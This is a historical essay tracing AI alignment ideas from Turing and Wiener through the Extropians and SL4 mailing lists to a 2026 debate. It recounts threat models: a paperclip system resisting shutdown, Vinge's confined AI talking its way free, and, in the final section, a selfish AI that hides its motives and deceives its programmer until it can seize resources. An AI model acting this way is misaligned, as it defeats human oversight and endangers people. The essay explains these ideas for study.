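# How AI Alignment Research Grew out of the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong

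## What alignment research is, and who worried about AI before the mailing lists

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI. Companies, universities and nonprofit institutes now employ people to work on alignment, and large philanthropic funders pay for some of the work. In the 1990s, the people who argued about the problem were mostly hobbyists on futurist mailing lists, a few hundred at most, and they had no settled name for it ("alignment" dates from 2014). The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the first organisations to after 2000 and the move into the mainstream to after 2012.

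### A machine that does what its owner asked

The problem can be explained without reference to advanced technology. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), illustrated it with a bottle factory in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). An owner programs the factory for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the stock of unsalable bottles may have bankrupted him. The factory works as programmed, but the owner wanted profit and specified output, and at some point making more bottles stopped increasing his profit.

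*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because a factory that made its owner rich by poisoning the town's water would be aligned with the owner but badly misaligned with the town.

The owner of a bottle factory can switch it off, but the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom later described a system that would have a reason to prevent this. The system is far more capable than any person, and its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory, and it has a reason to stop anyone from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden and colleagues consider one obvious fix, which is to ask for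 a million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. The system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep recounting, using as much of the planet as it can. The example is deliberately absurd. It also assumes that a very capable system would maximize a single quantity, which humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously do.

### The vocabulary

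Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that would follow if AI could design better AI, which then did the same; a very fast one is called a hard takeoff. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

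The singularity is the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future hard to predict, but writers use the word in several ways. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished these uses in *The Singularity* (2010). Some people mean any accelerating technological change with unpredictable results, and a few mean speed and intelligence literally going to infinity. Chalmers took the core sense to be an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

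Transhumanism is a movement based on the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes AI safety as closely tied to transhumanism from 2000 to 2012 and separating from it afterwards, while its connections with effective altruism grew stronger from 2013.

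### Turing and Wiener

Before 1950, almost all discussion of the danger of thinking machines was in fiction. The main exception was Samuel Butler's 1863 essay *Darwin among the Machines*. The mathematician Alan Turing raised the danger in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. Most of the talk concerns whether thinking machines are possible. Turing explained that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results. If the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a suitable program would make a computer behave like a brain. He added that people can give a machine orders without knowing what will result, much as a gardener plants a seed without understanding germination.

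The warning comes near the end, in a passage on why people dislike the idea of thinking machines. Turing warned that such a machine might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". He classed all this among the "irrational arguments" against thinking machines and didn't propose any way to deal with it.

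Wiener went much further in an article that began as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. He argued against the comforting belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, using IBM's checkers-playing machines as his example. These learning machines give numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained and mobility, and adjust the weights to fit the record of won and lost games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them.

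He thought people would eventually understand such machines, but perhaps too late. A machine works faster than people can follow, so it may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. He applied this to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably leave humanity "already wiped out", so its builders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country was destroyed. He concluded that people who could not interfere with a machine once it had started had better make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they wanted and not "a colorful imitation of it".

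Wiener also saw a problem that better instructions would not solve. He wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help but also subservient, and that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He expected the same conflict with machines to grow worse as they improved.

That September, Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal, *Science*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rule.

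Samuel may well have been right about wills, but his argument does not address the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by carrying out his stated intention. He also concedes more than he seems to by allowing for subsidiary intentions. The paperclip system's reason to prevent a shutdown is one of these, because it follows from the goal the system was given, although nobody put it in.

### Good's argument and Vinge's forecast

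The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked up the material in talks in 1962 and 1963, supplied the argument that most later writers start from. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of what he then offered was a theory of how the brain works, meant to help people build one. The famous argument takes up a few sentences:

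1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design, and those machines could do the same in turn.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
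5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Chalmers thought the argument deserved serious attention, but he also pointed out where opponents could challenge it. It assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems. It also infers what machines would do from what they could do, so Chalmers added the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

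In the third step, Good also leaves open how much better each new machine is. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, ability grows without limit. But if the first gain is 10 percent and every later gain is half the one before, ability levels off about 21 percent above where it began, which is too small a gain to be an explosion.

Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with a separate argument, published in 1985, for an explosion in computing speed, which could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months. The intervals keep halving, so they add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite level if physics allowed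 it.

The proviso in step five is where alignment comes in, and it is easy to leave out. Chalmers ended his quotation from Good just before it. Good had been plainer in a 1959 lecture for IBM, where he said that the outcome might be utopia or extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1965 he was leaving it to the machine to explain how to control it, which helps only if the machine is already trustworthy. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes the passage, including his remark that it was curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction.

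Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He popularized the idea ten years later with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. He predicted that the human era would end soon afterwards, and said the physical extinction of the human race was possible.

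He saw no way to prevent it, because if any government banned the work, somebody else would get there first. He also rejected the two safeguards he considered. The first was confinement, which the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge compared the confined machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely hit on "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The second safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, which competition would favour.

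The argument about confinement assumes that the AI wants to get out. Vinge barely discussed whether people could design a mind that did not want to. He remarked only that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human, because evolution has shaped humans for deadly competition.

### Why no field followed

These warnings led to no follow-up work, but not because they were obscure. The men who gave them spoke on the BBC and at a NASA symposium, and published in *Science* and *Advances in Computers*. The general public had heard of the worry too. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) told the readers of *Fortune* that people feared computers would push humanity into "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role".

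Nobody kept the discussion going. Turing gave another talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), on a BBC programme where a panel discussed each guest's presentation and moved on to another guest the next week. Samuel answered Wiener in print, and years later, in comments on Wiener's *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he was still criticizing Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". Vinge's list of thirty sources includes Good but omits Turing and Wiener. Nearly a third of it is fiction, and in one entry Vinge asks readers to help find a remark of Good's that he remembered from the 1960s. As late as 2013, Jonah Sinick wrote in a LessWrong post on Wiener's article that he was "struck by the strong overlap" with what people there had been saying about AI risk, which suggests that Wiener was not standard reading in the field.

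No institution took up the subject either, and all four men earned their living from other work. But in 1970 Good proposed an association to study the implications of superintelligent machines, thirty years before the first organisation listed in the *Timeline of AI safety*.

The biggest obstacle was probably the lack of anything to work on. Wiener told people to be sure of their purposes but didn't say how. Vinge thought the obvious safeguards would fail but didn't identify a problem for researchers to solve instead. There was also little to experiment on in 1960, when the most impressive learning machine played checkers. The people best placed to take up the question were busy building the machines. One of them, Samuel, believed humans would "necessarily be on top" because they had to understand a skill before they could program it.

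Chalmers, who called Good's article "largely unappreciated at the time", suggested that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off. That is likely part of it, but speculation did not hold back AI research itself. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and, as Burck reported, he still stood by the forecast in 1964. But Simon also had theorem-proving programs that other researchers could improve on, and they could not improve on a warning in the same way.

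### Five signs of a field

These gaps suggest what to look for in the mailing lists, institutes and companies that came later. A field needs a place to argue, where objections get answered and newcomers can read earlier discussions. It needs researchers who are paid to work on the problem, so that they aren't limited to their spare time. They need shared problems, stated clearly enough that one person can continue another's work and a third can tell whether it succeeded. The field needs a name, so that people can find one another and employers can advertise jobs. It also needs recognition from outsiders with no prior loyalty to the group, such as university departments, funders and informed critics, who consider the work worth supporting or refuting.

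The signs don't have to appear together or in that order, and a group can show several of them and still be wrong about AI. Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge had some recognition from outsiders, but as individuals who had made their reputations in other work. They had no common name for the subject, no jobs devoted to it and no agreed problems. A place to argue was the first of the missing signs to appear.

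## The Extropians mailing list in the 1990s

The Extropians mailing list grew out of a small magazine. Max More, a philosophy graduate student, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the journal *Extropy* in 1988. They used the title to mean the opposite of entropy, a growth in intelligence, order and vitality. More built a transhumanist philosophy around the idea, with principles such as boundless expansion, self-transformation and "dynamic optimism". Another principle, spontaneous order, gave the philosophy a libertarian streak. It came from economics and holds that order can arise without a planner, as prices do in a market. More and Bell later founded the Extropy Institute. More recalled in a comment at the newsletter Roots of Progress that they had no money when they started it.

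The institute's email list, which dates from the early 1990s, had far more influence than the institute itself. The LessWrong post *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 messages a day. People wrote about Mars, politics, AI, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and uploading (moving a human mind into a computer). A participant who joined after reading about the Extropians in *Wired* later wrote for CryptoCoinsNews that escaping death and taxes was "precisely what Extropy was all about" in its early days.

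Several members became well known. The archive contains messages from the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, Nick Bostrom (then a philosopher in London) and a self-taught teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, the designer Natasha Vita-More and Max More were "very active" on the list around the turn of the century, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). The cryptographer Wei Dai started threads there between 1997 and 2003, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

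### Hanson's attempt at a focused debate

By 1998 the singularity was a favourite subject on the list, but Hanson thought that people were discussing it badly. He complained that they all expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism "to really make progress". To get everyone discussing the same version, he invited 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's ideas (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list. I. J. Good, whose idea of an intelligence explosion Vinge had taken up, was invited but was not one of the thirteen. Hanson afterwards kept fifteen of the posts.

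Finney asked whether people could understand posthumans at all. Vinge had compared the gap to the one between people and goldfish, and others on the list used insects instead. An insect understands nothing about human society, so the analogy suggests that studying posthumans is hopeless. Finney objected that insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, so the comparison should be based on something they do have, a working model of the world built in by evolution. A butterfly's model treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches even thrive around humans. By analogy, people might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

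The argument is clever but not very reassuring, because the butterfly's model accounts for a person with a net but not for one who drains the meadow.

Hanson also objected to the goldfish comparison on the grounds that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans have general language and several sciences of mind. Another member, Damien Sullivan, made a similar argument using computers. He argued that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation, so a posthuman might differ from a human only in speed and memory, as one computer differs from another. But he allowed that some ideas might be too big for human memory, which could be a serious limit in practice.

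In his comment on Vinge, Bostrom wrote that if nothing about the world after the singularity could be known, there would be "no reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way". He thought a good deal could be known. Barring a serious mistake, a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, and it would have the technology to make the world fit them. So the way to predict the future was to work out what those values would be. He added that it might still be hard to calculate what the values implied. For example, someone who knew that a machine would maximize pleasure still wouldn't know what a universe full of maximal pleasure looks like.

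### The argument about speed

Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen during the debate, expected the change to be nearly instantaneous. Hanson called a passage from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. The passage describes computers designing ever faster computers and uses the same halving series as Ray Solomonoff's 1985 argument.

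Hanson asked what the rate of improvement was supposed to depend on. If it depended on all human thinking, the doubling time of computer hardware should have shrunk as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not shrunk to match. If it depended only on thinking about hardware research, progress should have sped up in proportion to the number of people working on hardware. Many more people did so than fifty years earlier, but progress had not kept pace with that increase. Nor would anyone expect doubling the number of researchers next year to halve the doubling time.

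Yudkowsky barely defended the passage. He replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, most importantly, improvements in the quality of thought. He believed in the singularity, he wrote, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." His own, bolder forecast was that with computing power equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

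In *Singularity*, posted on 14 September, Yudkowsky (1998) separated two ideas that people on the list kept running together. "Horizon" was a speeding up of history, like those brought about by farming, printing and industry. "Transcendence" was the remaking of the world by superintelligences. A machine no cleverer than an ordinary corporation, but running a thousand times faster, would make a year of progress in just under nine hours, even without feedback. Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect AI to get there before enhanced humans. An AI could rewrite its own code directly, while enhanced humans would have to invent better technology before they could improve their brains again. He also thought that the surgery would have to begin in infancy to be really effective.

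In his reply to Vinge, More disputed both the jump in intelligence and its effects. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but human cognitive scientists had not managed to raise human intelligence, and he saw no reason why an AI of the same ability should do better. He argued that speed alone would not help much, since "a very fast thinking dog still cannot play chess" (a remark he credited to Vinge). A superintelligence that did appear would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before the gains showed up in productivity. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", which might take years, decades or even centuries.

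The argument from existing humans is the weaker half of this objection, because a human-level AI would have advantages that a cognitive scientist lacks. Its builders could copy it, and it could edit its own program. The second half is harder to answer, because Yudkowsky's scenario of a year of progress every few hours assumes that the speed of thinking limits progress, which isn't true where progress depends on building something or waiting for an experiment.

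Hanson added that early work on intelligence would use up the easy improvements, just as schools teach the most valuable things first and each further year adds less. He also distinguished a one-time jump in output from a permanently faster rate of growth, two things often confused in talk of an explosion. If smarter workers made calculation cheaper, output would jump only once. He estimated that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their then-current pace, the economy would double about every two years. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario, but it would still mean growth of about 41 percent a year, so even the sceptical position in this debate implied a very strange future by ordinary standards.

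Vinge's own contribution disappointed Hanson. Vinge reduced his claim to two points. Superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He said he would bet first on a very hard takeoff from widely distributed computers, and second on no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle", and complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about when and how fast but wouldn't defend them.

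Yudkowsky summed up the fortnight in a parody of the King James Bible that ends, "And they are still debating." In it, each man sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. The economist finds that it must obey the laws of economics, and Yudkowsky, the "cognitive engineer," finds that intelligence is the source of all power.

### Would a superintelligence be good?

The fifteen posts that Hanson kept contain almost nothing about danger, partly because he chose them and had been trying to hold people to Vinge's concept. The subject does come up in the comments he collected beforehand. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, doubted that superintelligent machines would take over, because very intelligent beings may not want to. He gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who "never ran for President". Bostrom disagreed with the common idea that a sufficiently intelligent being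 would drop whatever goal it had for a worthier one. He found nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches. But he couldn't see why anybody would build one, and he assumed it would take a serious mistake to produce unintended values.

Yudkowsky opened his comment by warning that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He argued that nobody knows what is ultimately good, but that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding out and more likely to act on the answer. The best thing to do for now was therefore to create one. If it then exterminated humanity, he thought, it would have reasons that its victims would accept if they were clever enough to follow them. The argument depended on there being moral truths for the machine to discover, and he admitted that if there weren't any, he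 "could be suicidally wrong".

On 7 September, in the first days of the debate, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he was still sure the "Powers" (his word for superintelligences, borrowed from Vinge's fiction) would be ethical. He was no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He recommended going ahead anyway. He argued that some generation would have to choose between the singularity and extinction, so there was no point in delaying the choice.

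Six hours later a member who signed as den Otter (1998) objected that people couldn't rely on surviving. He wanted them to reach superintelligence by gradually enhancing themselves instead of building AIs. Yudkowsky answered that enhancement was too slow, that the world might not last that long, and that he trusted humans even less than AIs. In his next reply, on 9 September, den Otter wrote that enhancing humans would probably take longer than building AI, so people should weigh the chance of some other disaster during the delay against the chance that AI would end human existence. He thought they should ask "what's safer" rather than what was easier.

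The sharpest exchange came in December. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked. He wrote that a superintelligence might well recognize what is right without being motivated to do it, so its makers should build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human" and warned that an AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive forever and forbid them to change in any way, even to relieve their own boredom, until they were screaming. He added that any error in the original values might grow as the machine did. He saw a 1 percent chance that such constraints would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He instead wanted an AI that would look for correct answers.

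Bostrom and Yudkowsky had each found a flaw in the other's plan. Bostrom was right that a mind can know what is good without wanting to do it, and Yudkowsky's plan would fail if superintelligences were like that. Yudkowsky conceded that there would be "a REAL problem" if they weren't bound by morality, and he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". But he rightly objected that Bostrom had no method for writing down human values without a disastrous error, which was close to Wiener's worry about the "colorful imitation" of a purpose. When Bostrom suggested leaving the question of how to program the right values for another day, Yudkowsky replied "Let's. Please. Now." because he wanted to discuss it immediately.

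Some members were still optimistic in March 1999, when Billy Brown argued that a superintelligence would move on to technology so exotic that it wouldn't care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) questioned this, writing that it might kill everyone if it was even slightly better off with the atoms, and that the only protection was to make sure beforehand that it was ethical.

By the end of 1998 at the latest, people on the list knew about the danger and could state it clearly, but in these exchanges only a minority worried about it. Hanson and More, the leading sceptics, doubted that change would come so quickly. Yudkowsky, the member most eager to build a superintelligence, had decided that it would become moral without anyone having to make it so, though he changed his mind within a few years.

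### What the list passed on

The list mattered most for the people it brought together. A former Extropian recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky started a breakaway list for those who could discuss the most extreme technologies calmly. Wei Dai joined that list too, and later LessWrong. Hanson and Yudkowsky kept arguing for years about the speed of AI progress and held a much longer debate on it in 2008. More says that the novelist Charles Stross got many of the ideas in *Accelerando* from reading the Extropians list.

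Some of the vocabulary also lasted. Vinge distinguished between hard and soft takeoffs. Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than a human and improves itself. Members already knew Bostrom's "singleton", a single agency that controls the world, well enough to joke about it.

The Extropians also passed on a way of arguing. Members quoted one another line by line and answered each point in public, and students could challenge professors. Hanson's discussion was more formal, with a stated claim, invited critics and a published record. It forced Yudkowsky to withdraw a bad argument, which is more than the exchange between Wiener and Samuel had achieved. But nobody could run experiments, and it was nobody's job to follow up objections. "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power," Yudkowsky told den Otter, who agreed that this was a major flaw.

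### The reunion of January 2026

The list moved to a new platform after technical trouble and still exists. On 9 January 2026, four of its old members, Vita-More, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, met online for a debate organised by Vita-More's Human+ AI Project. Vita-More (2025) had billed it in *AI and Human Change* as an unscripted conversation between "four longtime friends with different views".

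Yudkowsky now argued that nobody should build a superintelligence. According to Mindplex, whose reviewer is an avowed transhumanist on the other side of the debate, he said that an AI could kill people without hating them if it had another use for their atoms. He thought that developers can't inspect the inner workings of current systems and that a superintelligence built by such methods would cause human extinction. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it set off a conventional war. He and Sandberg also discussed who had first thought of the paperclip maximizer, and each said that it might have been him.

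More replied that doing without AI would also mean deaths, because everyone now living is dying of ageing and advanced AI might prevent it. On her project page, Vita-More accuses Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction and of using metaphors that assume rigid goals and leave out the oversight and feedback that shape real systems. She told the others that although they were all good people who had known each other for decades, they weren't aligned either.

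Yudkowsky's opponents favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards, in the hope that one would catch what another missed. He thought that only perfect safety would be enough. Much of this disagreement depends on the question that More and Hanson had raised in 1998, of how quickly a superintelligence would gain power. If it takes years, people can notice and repair a failed safeguard, but if it takes hours they may not get the chance. More had returned to the subject the summer before the debate in "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", two essays for his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*.

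## The SL4 mailing list, 2000 to 2011

SL4 is short for "shock level 4", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky drew up in 1999 to describe how much of the future a person can face calmly. The writer Alvin Toffler had used "future shock" for the distress that too much change causes. The scale has five levels:

- Level 0 is the technology of everyday life.
- Level 1 is the frontier of present technology, which in 1999 meant things like virtual reality.
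- Level 2 is the ordinary furniture of science fiction, such as medical immortality and travel between planets.
- Level 3 includes nanotechnology, uploading and AI equal to humans, the usual diet of the Extropians.
- Level 4 is the singularity, with superintelligence and the end of life as anyone now knows it.

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, told its readers that they had probably picked the right level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones "flaky". People soon began using the scale to say what fascinated them. Yudkowsky wrote in October 2000 that he had meant it to measure what a person could "take in stride". By that standard, he put New Agers at about minus 3, because pyramids still impressed them. But he accepted the popular use and thought he should probably revise his description to match.

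A list for people at ease with level 4 was likely to attract people who thought it was coming, although someone can be at ease with an idea without believing it. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, claimed to be comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen.

Gordon Worley, an early member, recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky wanted such a list because he thought most people couldn't think coherently about technology several levels above what they knew. Yudkowsky had already announced a similar list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), where he said he would approve every subscriber. Strangers had to introduce themselves, and could do so by giving "a reason why I should be begging you to join".

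The first message on SL4 dates from 6 February 2000. Some accounts say the list began in 2001, but on 12 March 2000 a member forwarded it a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might cause something like human extinction within two generations. Three weeks later the chief executive of Fact Technologies replied that the solution was to extend human control of the universe, using the kind of technology his company was developing. He recommended Portico, a commercial telephone assistant, as a working example of the "social automation" this would involve, and considered it about as good a secretary as a high-school intern.

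### Who took part

The most important member after Yudkowsky was Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, first at the company Webmind and then with a system called Novamente. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued for regulation and posted critiques of Yudkowsky's plans for safe AI. Wei Dai posted to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Worley also associates Hal Finney, Max More, Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson with that period, but isn't sure which of them were on SL4 and which were only on the Extropians list.

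Yudkowsky ran SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, as he explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002). Moderators could step in, and members were supposed to discuss advanced topics without revisiting the basics. The subjects were often quite practical, though. In April 2001 one member listed the recent ones as an open-source seed AI, the public's reaction to the singularity, and how the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found the year before, should handle the media. Some members also role-played tests of confining an AI, and mostly kept the conversations secret.

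### Safe or dangerous by default

Worley remembers one question above the others, which was whether an AGI would be safe if people built it without taking special care. Yudkowsky argued at length that it would not. Worley was eventually convinced, but says some of the other people never were.

This was a large change for Yudkowsky, who in 1998 had expected a superintelligence to find out what was right and do it. He later said he began work on a theory of AI morality expecting to learn that AI was hard to get badly wrong, but found the opposite.

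Goertzel argued the other side in a message of 1 October 2000. He was not very worried about AI turning evil for reasons of its own, and was more afraid of "evil humans using AI in evil ways". He argued that human aggression comes from evolution among predators and prey, but that AI systems on the internet would develop by being useful to people, and the useful ones would be the ones that spread.

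That is a reasonable argument that an AI won't hate people, but it doesn't rule out one that harms them in pursuit of something else. Wiener's bottle factory didn't descend from predators either, yet it could bankrupt its owner by maximizing production.

Goertzel then pasted in several pages from his forthcoming book, which are less cheerful than the message above them. He describes a society of AI agents, each programmed to be happier when the others are happy. Such agents have a reason to give one another good answers and share resources, so the group works better than a group of selfish agents would. But a single selfish agent in a kind society has an advantage. Their owners notice this and release more selfish agents, and the kind society falls apart.

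Goertzel considered two remedies. A global authority could admit only compassionate agents, but he thought this would never work because nobody owns the internet. Compassionate agents could instead refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when they would gain from a deal. They would have to recognise selfishness, but selfish agents would learn to hide the signs, and some compassionate agents would show them by accident. Goertzel didn't solve this problem. He hoped that AIs would avoid the worst of human history because they could rewire themselves to be less violent, though they could presumably also make themselves more violent.

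### Fast or slow

Later that month Yudkowsky described their disagreement to the Extropians. Goertzel imagined an AI that became more intelligent slowly and kept working within a human economy. Yudkowsky expected it to surpass human abilities very quickly. He hoped either to persuade Goertzel of this or to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for the fast case.

The second request is more interesting because it doesn't depend on who is right about speed. Safeguards built for a fast transition should still work in a slow one, but the reverse may not be true. But overdesign takes time, and if a fast transition is unlikely enough, the careful builder loses to a careless one by taking an unnecessary precaution.

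By February 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky were trying to specify which kind of self-improvement would be fast. Goertzel distinguished a mind that learns better ways of learning while its basic machinery stays fixed, as a human does, from one that can alter its own neurons and one that can replace them with something else entirely. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing "weak" from "strong" self-improvement. In the weak kind, an outside process of roughly constant power improves a growing store of material. In human culture, for example, each discovery makes the next one easier, but the brains making the discoveries stay the same. In the strong kind, the improvements also improve the process that produces them.

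He pointed out that weak self-improvement has tended to be roughly exponential, but that this is little evidence of how strong self-improvement would proceed. A self-improving AI might progress more slowly than an exponential at first and faster later. This is a fair reply to Hanson, who in 1998 had used the history of computing and the economy to argue against an explosion, but it also removes that history as a reason to expect one.

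That June, in a thread called "How hard a Singularity?", the two men argued over a more concrete question, whether an AI would first master human language or its own source code. Yudkowsky thought code would come first, because an AI could run experiments on code quickly and check the results without knowing anything about the outside world. Human language, he wrote, "is located in another galaxy by comparison". Goertzel thought language would come first, because most sentences need only simple reasoning and most programs need a lot of it, "which is why most people can't code". He also argued that people learn to write proofs and programs largely from examples, picking up methods that no textbook states. He expected an AI to learn the same way, by reading people's work and solving problems alongside them, well before it could make drastic changes to itself.

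The order matters because people would have a long time to get to know an AI that learned from them first, whereas one that rewrote itself first might pass the human level before anyone could talk with it. Goertzel said Yudkowsky's approach would therefore mean a smaller gap between human-level and vastly superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky agreed. Goertzel added that he thought the approach was very unlikely to work in the foreseeable future, but that he would be "very happy to be proved wrong!!"

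Goertzel was right on the narrow question. The language models of the 2020s could write fluent English before they could write much useful software, and they learned to program largely from human-written code. This doesn't settle how fast AI would advance once such a system can improve its successors.

### Theory first, or a young AI first

Both men wanted to influence how the singularity turned out. Goertzel credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with nudging it in a better direction, but Yudkowsky replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) that Kurzweil only wanted to predict it. He said that whenever he had raised the idea of influencing it, Kurzweil had responded with "blank incomprehension".

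They disagreed about what to do first. In a 2002 essay, Goertzel proposed giving Novamente its values through a mixture of programming and "experiential teaching", and tried to work out which value systems would survive as an AI repeatedly modified itself. But he doubted that anyone yet knew enough about AGI to work out a full theory of its morality, and expected to learn what was needed by building and raising young AIs. He would accept that such a theory was necessary for safety if that became clear along the way.

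Yudkowsky's main objection, which he put to Goertzel on another mailing list in early 2003, was that it might not become clear. Some mistakes give no sign of themselves until it is too late, and only a theory would tell a programmer which ones. His example has these steps:

1. A programmer believes that morality is rational self-interest, and that AIs can improve only gradually. On this basis the programmer builds a completely selfish AI.
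2. While the AI is weak, it depends on the programmer, who punishes it for behaving badly. Cooperating is in its interest, so it cooperates.
3. The programmer sees it learning to be good, just as the theory predicted.
4. The AI becomes clever enough to see that the programmer is wrong on both counts. It can improve quickly, and once it has, it will gain more by using people's atoms than by trading with them.
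5. It keeps this to itself, tells the programmer what the programmer hopes to hear, and asks for laboratory access to develop a new antibiotic.
6. A year later it has turned the solar system into computers.

The programmer learns nothing about the AI's motives by raising it, because a selfish AI and a kind one behave alike as long as the programmer has power over them. This is the strongest point either man made. Anyone who judges an AI by its behaviour needs some reason to think it will behave the same way when it no longer has to.

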